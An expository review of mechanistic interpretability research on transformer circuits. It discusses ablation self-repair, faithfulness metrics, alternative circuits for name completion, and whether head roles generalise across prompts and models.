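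The team suggested that dropout might explain this. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so it could make the model robust to missing heads. They didn't test this explanation.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation after ablating important heads or layers, and called it the hydra effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that some of this self-repair comes from the model's final normalisation rather than from other heads. Before calculating its logits, a model normalises the final residual stream vector, which involves dividing it by a measure of its size. If removing a head makes this vector smaller, the division scales up everything that remains. In Pythia-160M, only this normalisation can respond to the removal of a head in the last layer, but the model still compensated for part of the loss.

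Self-repair makes a small drop after ablation hard to interpret. The head may be unimportant, another head may have replaced it, or normalisation may have amplified the remaining signals. In the last case, a search for a backup head would find nothing. A large drop is better evidence that the model depends on the head. Researchers can't add a fixed correction for self-repair because the amount of repair is noisy.

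### How the choice of test affects the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that define an ablation test. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. The table shows three of them. The docstring study looked at how a model completes the documentation of Python functions.

| Choice | Name completion (2022) | ACDC (2023) | Docstring (2023) |
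|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Heads | Heads and MLPs | Heads |
| What the test replaces | Whole outputs | Single connections | Whole outputs |
| Replacement value | Average | Value on the corrupted prompt | Value on the clean prompt |
| Positions | Specific positions | All | All |
| Prompt in the tested run | Clean | Clean | Corrupted |
| Where the test intervenes | Outside the circuit | Outside the circuit | Inside the circuit |

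These choices determine what a circuit has to do to score well. In the docstring test, the researchers restored the clean outputs of the circuit's heads in a corrupted run. Those outputs could then reach every later component, including those outside the circuit. The ACDC test prevents this because clean information can travel only along the selected connections.

When Miller and colleagues retested published circuits, small changes to the method often led to very different scores. They conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. They also point out that Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads but tested whole heads. The 87% therefore supports Wang and colleagues' choice of heads, but is much weaker evidence for the connections between them.

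Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
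- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an extra connection added at random.

They tested two circuits that programmers had built into transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. One of the four performs the greater-than task, which is to complete phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

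| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference will probably score slightly below the model on most prompts, and so fail, even if it captures most of the mechanism. A pass means only that the test found no clear departure from the ideal.

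The name-completion circuit passed the 2022 minimality test but failed this one, which examines connections instead of heads and compares them with random additions. Shi and colleagues report that the discovered circuits are still far from random, but that two could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

An average score can also hide failures on individual prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, list the inputs on which circuits differ most from the full model. In one docstring example, the full model correctly predicted "node" as the next argument, while the circuit predicted "file", a word from the corrupted prompt, so components outside the circuit must have mattered on this prompt. Some of the largest differences are less serious. On one greater-than prompt, the circuit and the model both ranked "95" first and differed only in the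 alternatives.

According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also found that the name-completion circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary types of prompt. Franco and colleagues suggested a possible reason in 2026. They found that different sentence templates for this task lead to different circuits in the same model, so one circuit for all templates may fit some of them poorly.

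### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different connections also work differently. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, so the right answer was the target. They grouped prompts by how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

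In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), two circuits from different bands shared an average of 36.6% of their combined connections. Circuits from the same band shared 38.5%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on new samples. Circuits for rare words were slightly larger in most of the models. Someone who compared only the lists of connections might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

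To test this, the team started with a strict core of the connections found in all five conditions. In the largest model, this core had only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. The team then added the connections found for just one band. On other bands, these connections gave 81% to 97% of the accuracy gain they gave on their own, so they don't seem to be specialised for rare or common words.

The team also tried a looser core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions. In every model except the smallest, the looser core closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits. The strict core probably did badly because it excludes a connection if even one search selects a substitute.

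These results could also mean that the tests can't detect real differences. As a positive control, the team trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the rest of the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and memorised answers depended on MLPs. The same search found circuits that overlapped much less between the two rules (21%) than within the same rule (79%). Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

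The control shows that the method can detect two very different mechanisms, but it could still miss a subtler difference. ACDC keeps or removes each connection at all positions at once, so two circuits that use the same connection at different positions could look interchangeable. The team also repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where 94% to 99% of the benefit carried over between bands.

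### Testing connections instead of whole heads

Bayat Makou and colleagues scored their circuits in two ways. The strict method keeps only the connections the search selected. The looser method, which they say most circuit studies use, keeps every outgoing connection from any head or MLP with at least one selected connection. For example, if the search selects a head because it affects one later head, the looser method also keeps its connections to all the other later heads.

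In the largest model, the strict core had about 12% accuracy when the team kept only its selected connections, and about 97% when they kept all outgoing connections from the same components. That is a gain of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in the smallest model. Keeping all outgoing connections can improve the full circuits less, because they already reached 88% in the largest model with only their selected connections. Still, the strict core's results show that a good score for a set of components is weak evidence for the connections between them.

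The circuits' accuracy also depended on the replacement value. On their own band, it ranged across models from 42% to 96% under resample ablation, but only from 14% to 68% under mean ablation. ACDC had selected the connections using resample ablation, which probably raised the circuits' accuracy under that method.

### Two circuits that share 4% of their connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits for the same task. They fitted a learned mask over GPT-2's connections, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits. For name completion, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every prompt, even with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct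 connections across both, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

Across 20 such searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, circuits found from different random starting points had 20 connections in common. The team concludes that a task has many valid circuits, and that these circuits are active during normal operation rather than only serving as backups.

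There is much stronger evidence that many valid circuits exist than that the model normally uses them all. Removing the first circuit lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, roughly the level of guessing, even though almost all of the second circuit was still in place. The second circuit can produce the answers by itself, but what was left of it couldn't do so alongside the rest of the model. The 11 shared connections may also matter more than one would expect from so few, since they had over 90% accuracy by themselves.

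The team reduced those 11 connections to three, which form a single path:

1. The input goes to the first MLP.
2. The first MLP feeds the values of head 10.7.
3. Head 10.7 writes to the output.

This path chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts. But in the full model, 10.7 is the copy suppression head, and its direct effect works against the right name. A likely explanation is that the head receives no information through its queries or keys in this reduced circuit, so it spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more. The circuit would then get the answer by counting names, without the S-inhibition heads or the name movers, so it probably doesn't explain how the full model gets the answer.

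Even these three connections aren't always necessary. When the team excluded them, the search couldn't find an accurate circuit for all the prompts together, but it could find one when all the prompts had the names in the same order.

More demanding tests reduce the number of alternative circuits. Using a different search method, Chen, Jin and colleagues compared circuits selected only for choosing the right name with circuits selected to match all of the model's output probabilities. Repeated searches shared 35 of 644 connections in the first case and 226 of 787 in the second. Choosing between two names allows many different circuits because many combinations of contributions can put the right name ahead.

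A better search method may not identify a single correct circuit, because even an exhaustive search can leave several explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network's internal states when the team intervened on them. The networks had no attention heads, so the results don't show how common the problem is in transformers.

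### Could different circuits carry out the same algorithm?

One reply is that these circuits carry out the same steps with different components. The backup name movers fit this description fairly well. When the name movers are missing, several other heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. So the claim that the model copies the unrepeated name can still be right, even though different heads do the copying.

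The copying study also supports this reply. The previous-token and induction heads that the standard copying mechanism needs were concentrated in the strict core. That core included every head the team had labelled as an induction head in the 1-billion-parameter model, and seven of eight in the 410-million-parameter model. The circuits therefore share the main parts of a known mechanism and differ mostly in other connections.

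The team also replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another frequency band. In all but the smallest model, the output then matched the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But the replacement worked best in late layers, where the vector probably already contained the answer, so the experiment reveals little about how the model found it.

However, two circuits can give the same answers using different algorithms. The three-connection circuit seems to count names, while the 2022 circuit finds the position of the repeated name. Researchers who claim that two circuits share an algorithm need to test them on prompts where other algorithms would give different answers. For example, if both names occur twice, counting them doesn't favor either one.

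Even strong evidence for an algorithm wouldn't show that particular heads are the only ones that can carry it out. The 5% drop shows that the three name movers are not the only ones. It is still reasonable to say that they contribute most to the right answer when the model is intact, because Wang and colleagues measured their direct effects without removing other heads. But someone who assumed that no other heads could do the job, and removed these three to stop GPT-2 small from answering "Mary", would find that it usually still gave that answer.

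## Do the labels hold for other prompts and other models?

Wang and colleagues proposed a three-step rule for name completion that drops any repeated name and outputs the one that remains. In their main prompts, only the wrong name occurs twice, so the rule always gives the right answer. A better test would use prompts on which the rule should fail, like those Tang, Zhao and colleagues used for the removal tag in the box tasks.

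### Repeating the right name

Wang and colleagues built such prompts by adding a sentence about the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part about the gift. Both names then occur twice, so the rule drops both and has nothing left to output. As a control, they used the same templates with the extra sentence about John instead.

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
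|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The rule correctly predicts which extra sentence causes errors. But a model that had only this rule would guess between the two names and be wrong about half the time. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on about 77% of the prompts, so it must also use other information.

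Another simple rule is to output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. It gives "Mary" on all three kinds of prompt, so it can't explain why a second "Mary" causes so many errors. The model's behaviour falls somewhere between the two rules.

An informal experiment from August 2026 put the second "Mary" in a place name. It compared prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with matched prompts about "Cedar Park". Across 128 pairs, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt, and the logit difference fell by an average of 0.23.

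The duplicate-token heads still responded to the repetition. At the second "Mary", they put more than half of their attention on the first, compared with almost none at "Cedar". Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to make the model avoid it. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", although two of them shifted partly towards the extra "Mary". They may read some repetitions and not others, but the experiment measured only attention and accuracy, so it can't show which heads are responsible for the selection.

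The two experiments are compatible because their prompts differ in several ways. In the 2022 prompts, the second "Mary" is a person and the subject of her own sentence. In the later prompts, it is part of a place name and is in the same sentence as the first "Mary". Either difference could explain the smaller effect. The rule leaves out grammar and meaning, so we can't use it to predict which repetitions will matter.

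### A circuit that outperforms the model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the 26-head circuit itself on prompts with repeated names. One kind of prompt added "Mary was happy" between the usual clauses, and another added both that and "Mary sat on a bench". They used 200 prompts of each kind, and the table gives the average logit differences.

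| Prompts | Full model | 2022 circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The 2022 circuit does better than the full model on the new prompts, which counts against it as an explanation of that model. Nainani and colleagues traced the problem to the way researchers test circuits. In the 2022 circuit, the duplicate-token heads act only at the second "John", so mean ablation removes anything they write at the extra "Mary". The circuit therefore detects only that "John" is repeated, which in effect reveals that "Mary" is the answer.

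The team calls this "S2 hacking", after their abbreviation for the second "John", and stresses that it isn't how the full model solves the task. For example, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the circuit.

The team then repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same heads in the same roles. They had to add ten connections for each extra "Mary" so that the duplicate-token and previous-token heads could act there too. With these connections, the circuit reproduced 77% of the model's logit difference when "Mary" appeared twice and 79% when it appeared three times, compared with 90% on the original prompts.

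This is fairly good evidence that the labels hold on these prompts, even though the three-step rule doesn't. The team built the new circuits by extending the old one, which made them more likely to find the same heads. But they also tested every head in the model for direct effects on the output and on the name movers' queries, and no new heads stood out.

The model still has to select which of the two repeated names not to output. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually answers correctly. Both the model and the extended circuit also did better when "Mary" came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous-token head 2.2 contributes to this, because it attends more strongly to whichever name came first. They leave a detailed study of how the model selects between the names to future work.

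The prompts with three occurrences of "Mary" also help rule out counting. The three-connection circuit in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* seems to predict the name that occurs less often, which would be "John" here. The full model still favors "Mary" on average, so counting can't be its main method.

### One task, several families of circuits

A circuit that researchers find by averaging over many prompts can hide differences between those prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced ACC++, which traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. For each head that attends strongly to a token, it works as follows:

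1. Split the matrix that compares the head's queries and keys into separate directions.
2. Treat each combination of an earlier component and one of these directions as a possible signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the head's attention to that token.
4. Remove the strongest signals one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit.

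The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer and repeats these steps further upstream. For name completion in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits averaged 85 components and 154 connections. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so part of each chain remains unexplained.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for prompts that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups based on which name came first, and the wording of the prompt made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed smaller groups based on wording.

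Two circuits with the same heads can be in different groups, because the comparison includes the signals between heads. Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but the signals that enter its query are very different in each. When "Mary" is the second name, several heads mark the name as the second item in a pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last word, and head 9.9 attends to the name that matches. When "Mary" comes first, the signals are described more generally, for example as marking a token that completes a sequence.

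This agrees quite well with Kissane and colleagues' finding that the position signal depends on whether a name comes before or after "and". The two teams used different methods, which makes a shared error less likely. The descriptions are less reliable, because a language model wrote them and this comparison uses one representative prompt from each group. In a larger automated test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted their strongest examples better than it fitted random text. Franco and colleagues call their interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

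They found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. The same components worked in all four languages, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. The label "name mover" may therefore hold for all these prompts, but a description of what determines where the head attends may hold for only some.

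### The same heads on a different task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether the name-completion heads are also used in other tasks, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They used GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had briefly examined GPT-2 medium and found that some heads that directly affected its answers attended to neither name.

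Merullo and colleagues searched GPT-2 medium more thoroughly and found all the main types of head from GPT-2 small, but one type behaves differently. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right answer, but the negative mover in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of that name, which is the wrong answer. Head 19.1 had the largest effect of any head in the team's path patching. The label is accurate in both models, since both kinds of head lower the logit of the name they attend to, but you can't tell from the label whether a head helps the model answer correctly.

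The team then searched for the circuit the model uses for a second task, which is to give the colour of one of three objects listed in the prompt, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. The model's answer was always one of the three colours, but it was correct only 49.6% of the time.

When the team kept the top 2% of heads at each stage, 25 of the 32 heads (78%) were common to both tasks. The duplicate-token, induction and mover heads were largely the same. The main difference was how the model directs the movers. In name completion, inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong tokens, while in the colour task, *content gatherer heads* steer them toward the right ones by carrying information about the question to the last position. When the team blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance.

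The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. The team reasoned that the heads would help if they attended only to the wrong colours. They forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to do this:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
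| All four heads | 93.7% |

The researchers used their own knowledge of which colours were wrong to change the heads, so the gain in accuracy doesn't mean that the model could have identified those colours itself. The change is still a good test of what the heads do, because the name-completion circuit implies a specific effect on the movers. When the researchers changed the inhibition heads, the movers attended less to the wrong colours and contributed more to the right answer's logit, as predicted. The result for the negative mover is weaker evidence about how the inhibition heads affect the movers, because the negative mover lowers the logits directly.

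These results also suggest a broader label for the S-inhibition heads. In the colour task, these heads reduce attention to options that aren't names or grammatical subjects and don't need to appear twice.

### Attention screens in three larger models

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium have similar designs and training. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which differ more from each other. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token.

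For name completion, Xu screened heads for four attention patterns. The previous-token and induction screens use the cutoffs from Xu's three-step recipe. For name movers, Xu took the five heads whose attention from the end of the prompt most favours the right name over the wrong one. For S-inhibition, Xu took five heads that attend from the same position mainly to the wrong name. Xu then mean-ablated each set. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and, where available, the average and standard deviation for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

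| Screen | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 (random: +2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (random: −9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (random: −0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (random: −4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (random: −6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (random: −10.6 ± 13.5) |

A different screen has the largest effect in each model. Xu concludes that the models solve the same task in different ways and that researchers should search each new model from scratch.

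The difference depends partly on the measure. Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right name above every other token. OLMoE ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% it ranks a word that isn't a name above both. Accuracy can therefore change just because the model becomes more or less likely to output a name, which may explain why removing OLMoE's previous-token heads appears to help.

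In OLMoE, ablating the heads selected by the S-inhibition screen lowered the logit difference, the measure Wang and colleagues used, from 3.95 to 0.95. Ablating the heads this screen selects therefore has a substantial effect in all three models on at least one of the two measures.

The table's largest effect, −82 for previous-token heads in Pythia, has no random control. Previous-token heads act early and probably supply information to many later heads, so removing them all could damage much more than name completion. The result shows that the model depends on these heads, but not that they determine which name it predicts.

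### Did the role fail, or only the screen?

Xu's screens select heads by where they attend, but the 2022 roles also depend on what the heads do, and heads with the same attention patterns can have different effects. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to "Mary" just as the name movers do, so a name-mover screen could select both. Removing both together could leave accuracy unchanged or even raise it, as in Pythia 1B. Similarly, GPT-2 medium's negative mover could pass the S-inhibition screen, although it affects the logits directly.

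Xu's ablation test might also rank the name movers as unimportant in GPT-2 small, the model in which the 2022 team first described them, because backup heads compensate when the name movers are ablated.

There is good evidence that an attention screen can find important heads in one model and miss them in another. The evidence that Pythia, OLMo or OLMoE lacks name movers or S-inhibition heads is much weaker. Path patching from the S-inhibition candidates into the queries of heads that write the answer would test this more directly.

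Xu also studied three other tasks, which show that a screen can select heads that fit the intended role poorly. One is to continue a sequence such as the days of the week. In earlier research, the heads that do this attended mainly to the current item, but Pythia's top candidate gave that item only 7% of its attention and the previous token 91%.

Another task is to recall which of two cities a person lives in. In Pythia, removing the five heads the screen selected raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, and Xu suggests that their output interferes with the task. With heads of this kind excluded, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same correction failed in OLMo, where some of the heads it would discard help with the task.

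The table lists the leading screen for each task and model, and the change in accuracy in percentage points. A "task screen" is a screen designed for that task.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the name | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name mover, −18 |
| Give a later year | Task screen, −69 | Task screen, −1 (logit difference −2.0) | Previous-token, −6 |
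| Continue the sequence | Task screen, −38 | Task screen, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Recall the city | Corrected task screen, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

According to Xu, no two of the twelve cases have both the same leading screen and a similar effect. Whether that is true depends on what counts as similar. The previous-token screen leads in five cases, and its effects on recalling the city in OLMo and OLMoE are only about six points apart.

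Some of the random controls also vary too much to support a firm conclusion. In the sequence task, removing five random heads from the same layers lowered Pythia's accuracy by an average of 21 points, with a standard deviation of 29.5 and a maximum drop of 73. Removing the screened heads lowered it by 38 points, well within that range. In OLMo, removing the five screened heads lowered accuracy by 81 points, but all five are in the first layer, and removing random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average. Much of the 81-point drop is therefore probably not specific to the selected heads. Xu acknowledges this problem with early layers. The control for the later-year task in Pythia is much clearer, since removing random heads had no effect.

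### Which GPT-2 failed the task?

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't complete the names. It gave the right name only 13% of the time and ranked it above the wrong one on 57% of prompts. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

The two studies probably used different models. In the first paper of the series, Xu lists "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained with nanoGPT, a public reimplementation, on a web dataset called FineWeb. It has the same number of layers and heads as OpenAI's model but different training data and weights. The later paper doesn't specify which version failed, so this is an inference, but it would explain why the results differ. If the models were different, the failure would show that a model of the same size and design doesn't always learn the task, but it wouldn't be evidence about the 2022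 circuit.

### Consistency within a family and at larger sizes

Roles may transfer better between models from the same family. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues reported in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that circuits were consistent across Pythia models of different sizes. This is compatible with Xu's results, because Xu compared models that differ in design, training data or both, while the Pythia models share both.

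Xu tested only one training run of each larger model, so differences between runs could account for some of the variation. The important heads differed between the six runs of Xu's small model, but it is unknown whether the leading type of head also varies between runs of the larger models.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models. Tang, Zhao and colleagues used path patching to trace a chain in CodeLlama-13B, which has about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Yang and colleagues found their symbolic mechanism in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, but didn't test the connections between the mechanism's stages. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues used circuit analysis to study how Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions. Merullo and colleagues took the name "content gatherer" from that study for heads in GPT-2 medium because they seemed to play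 a similar role.
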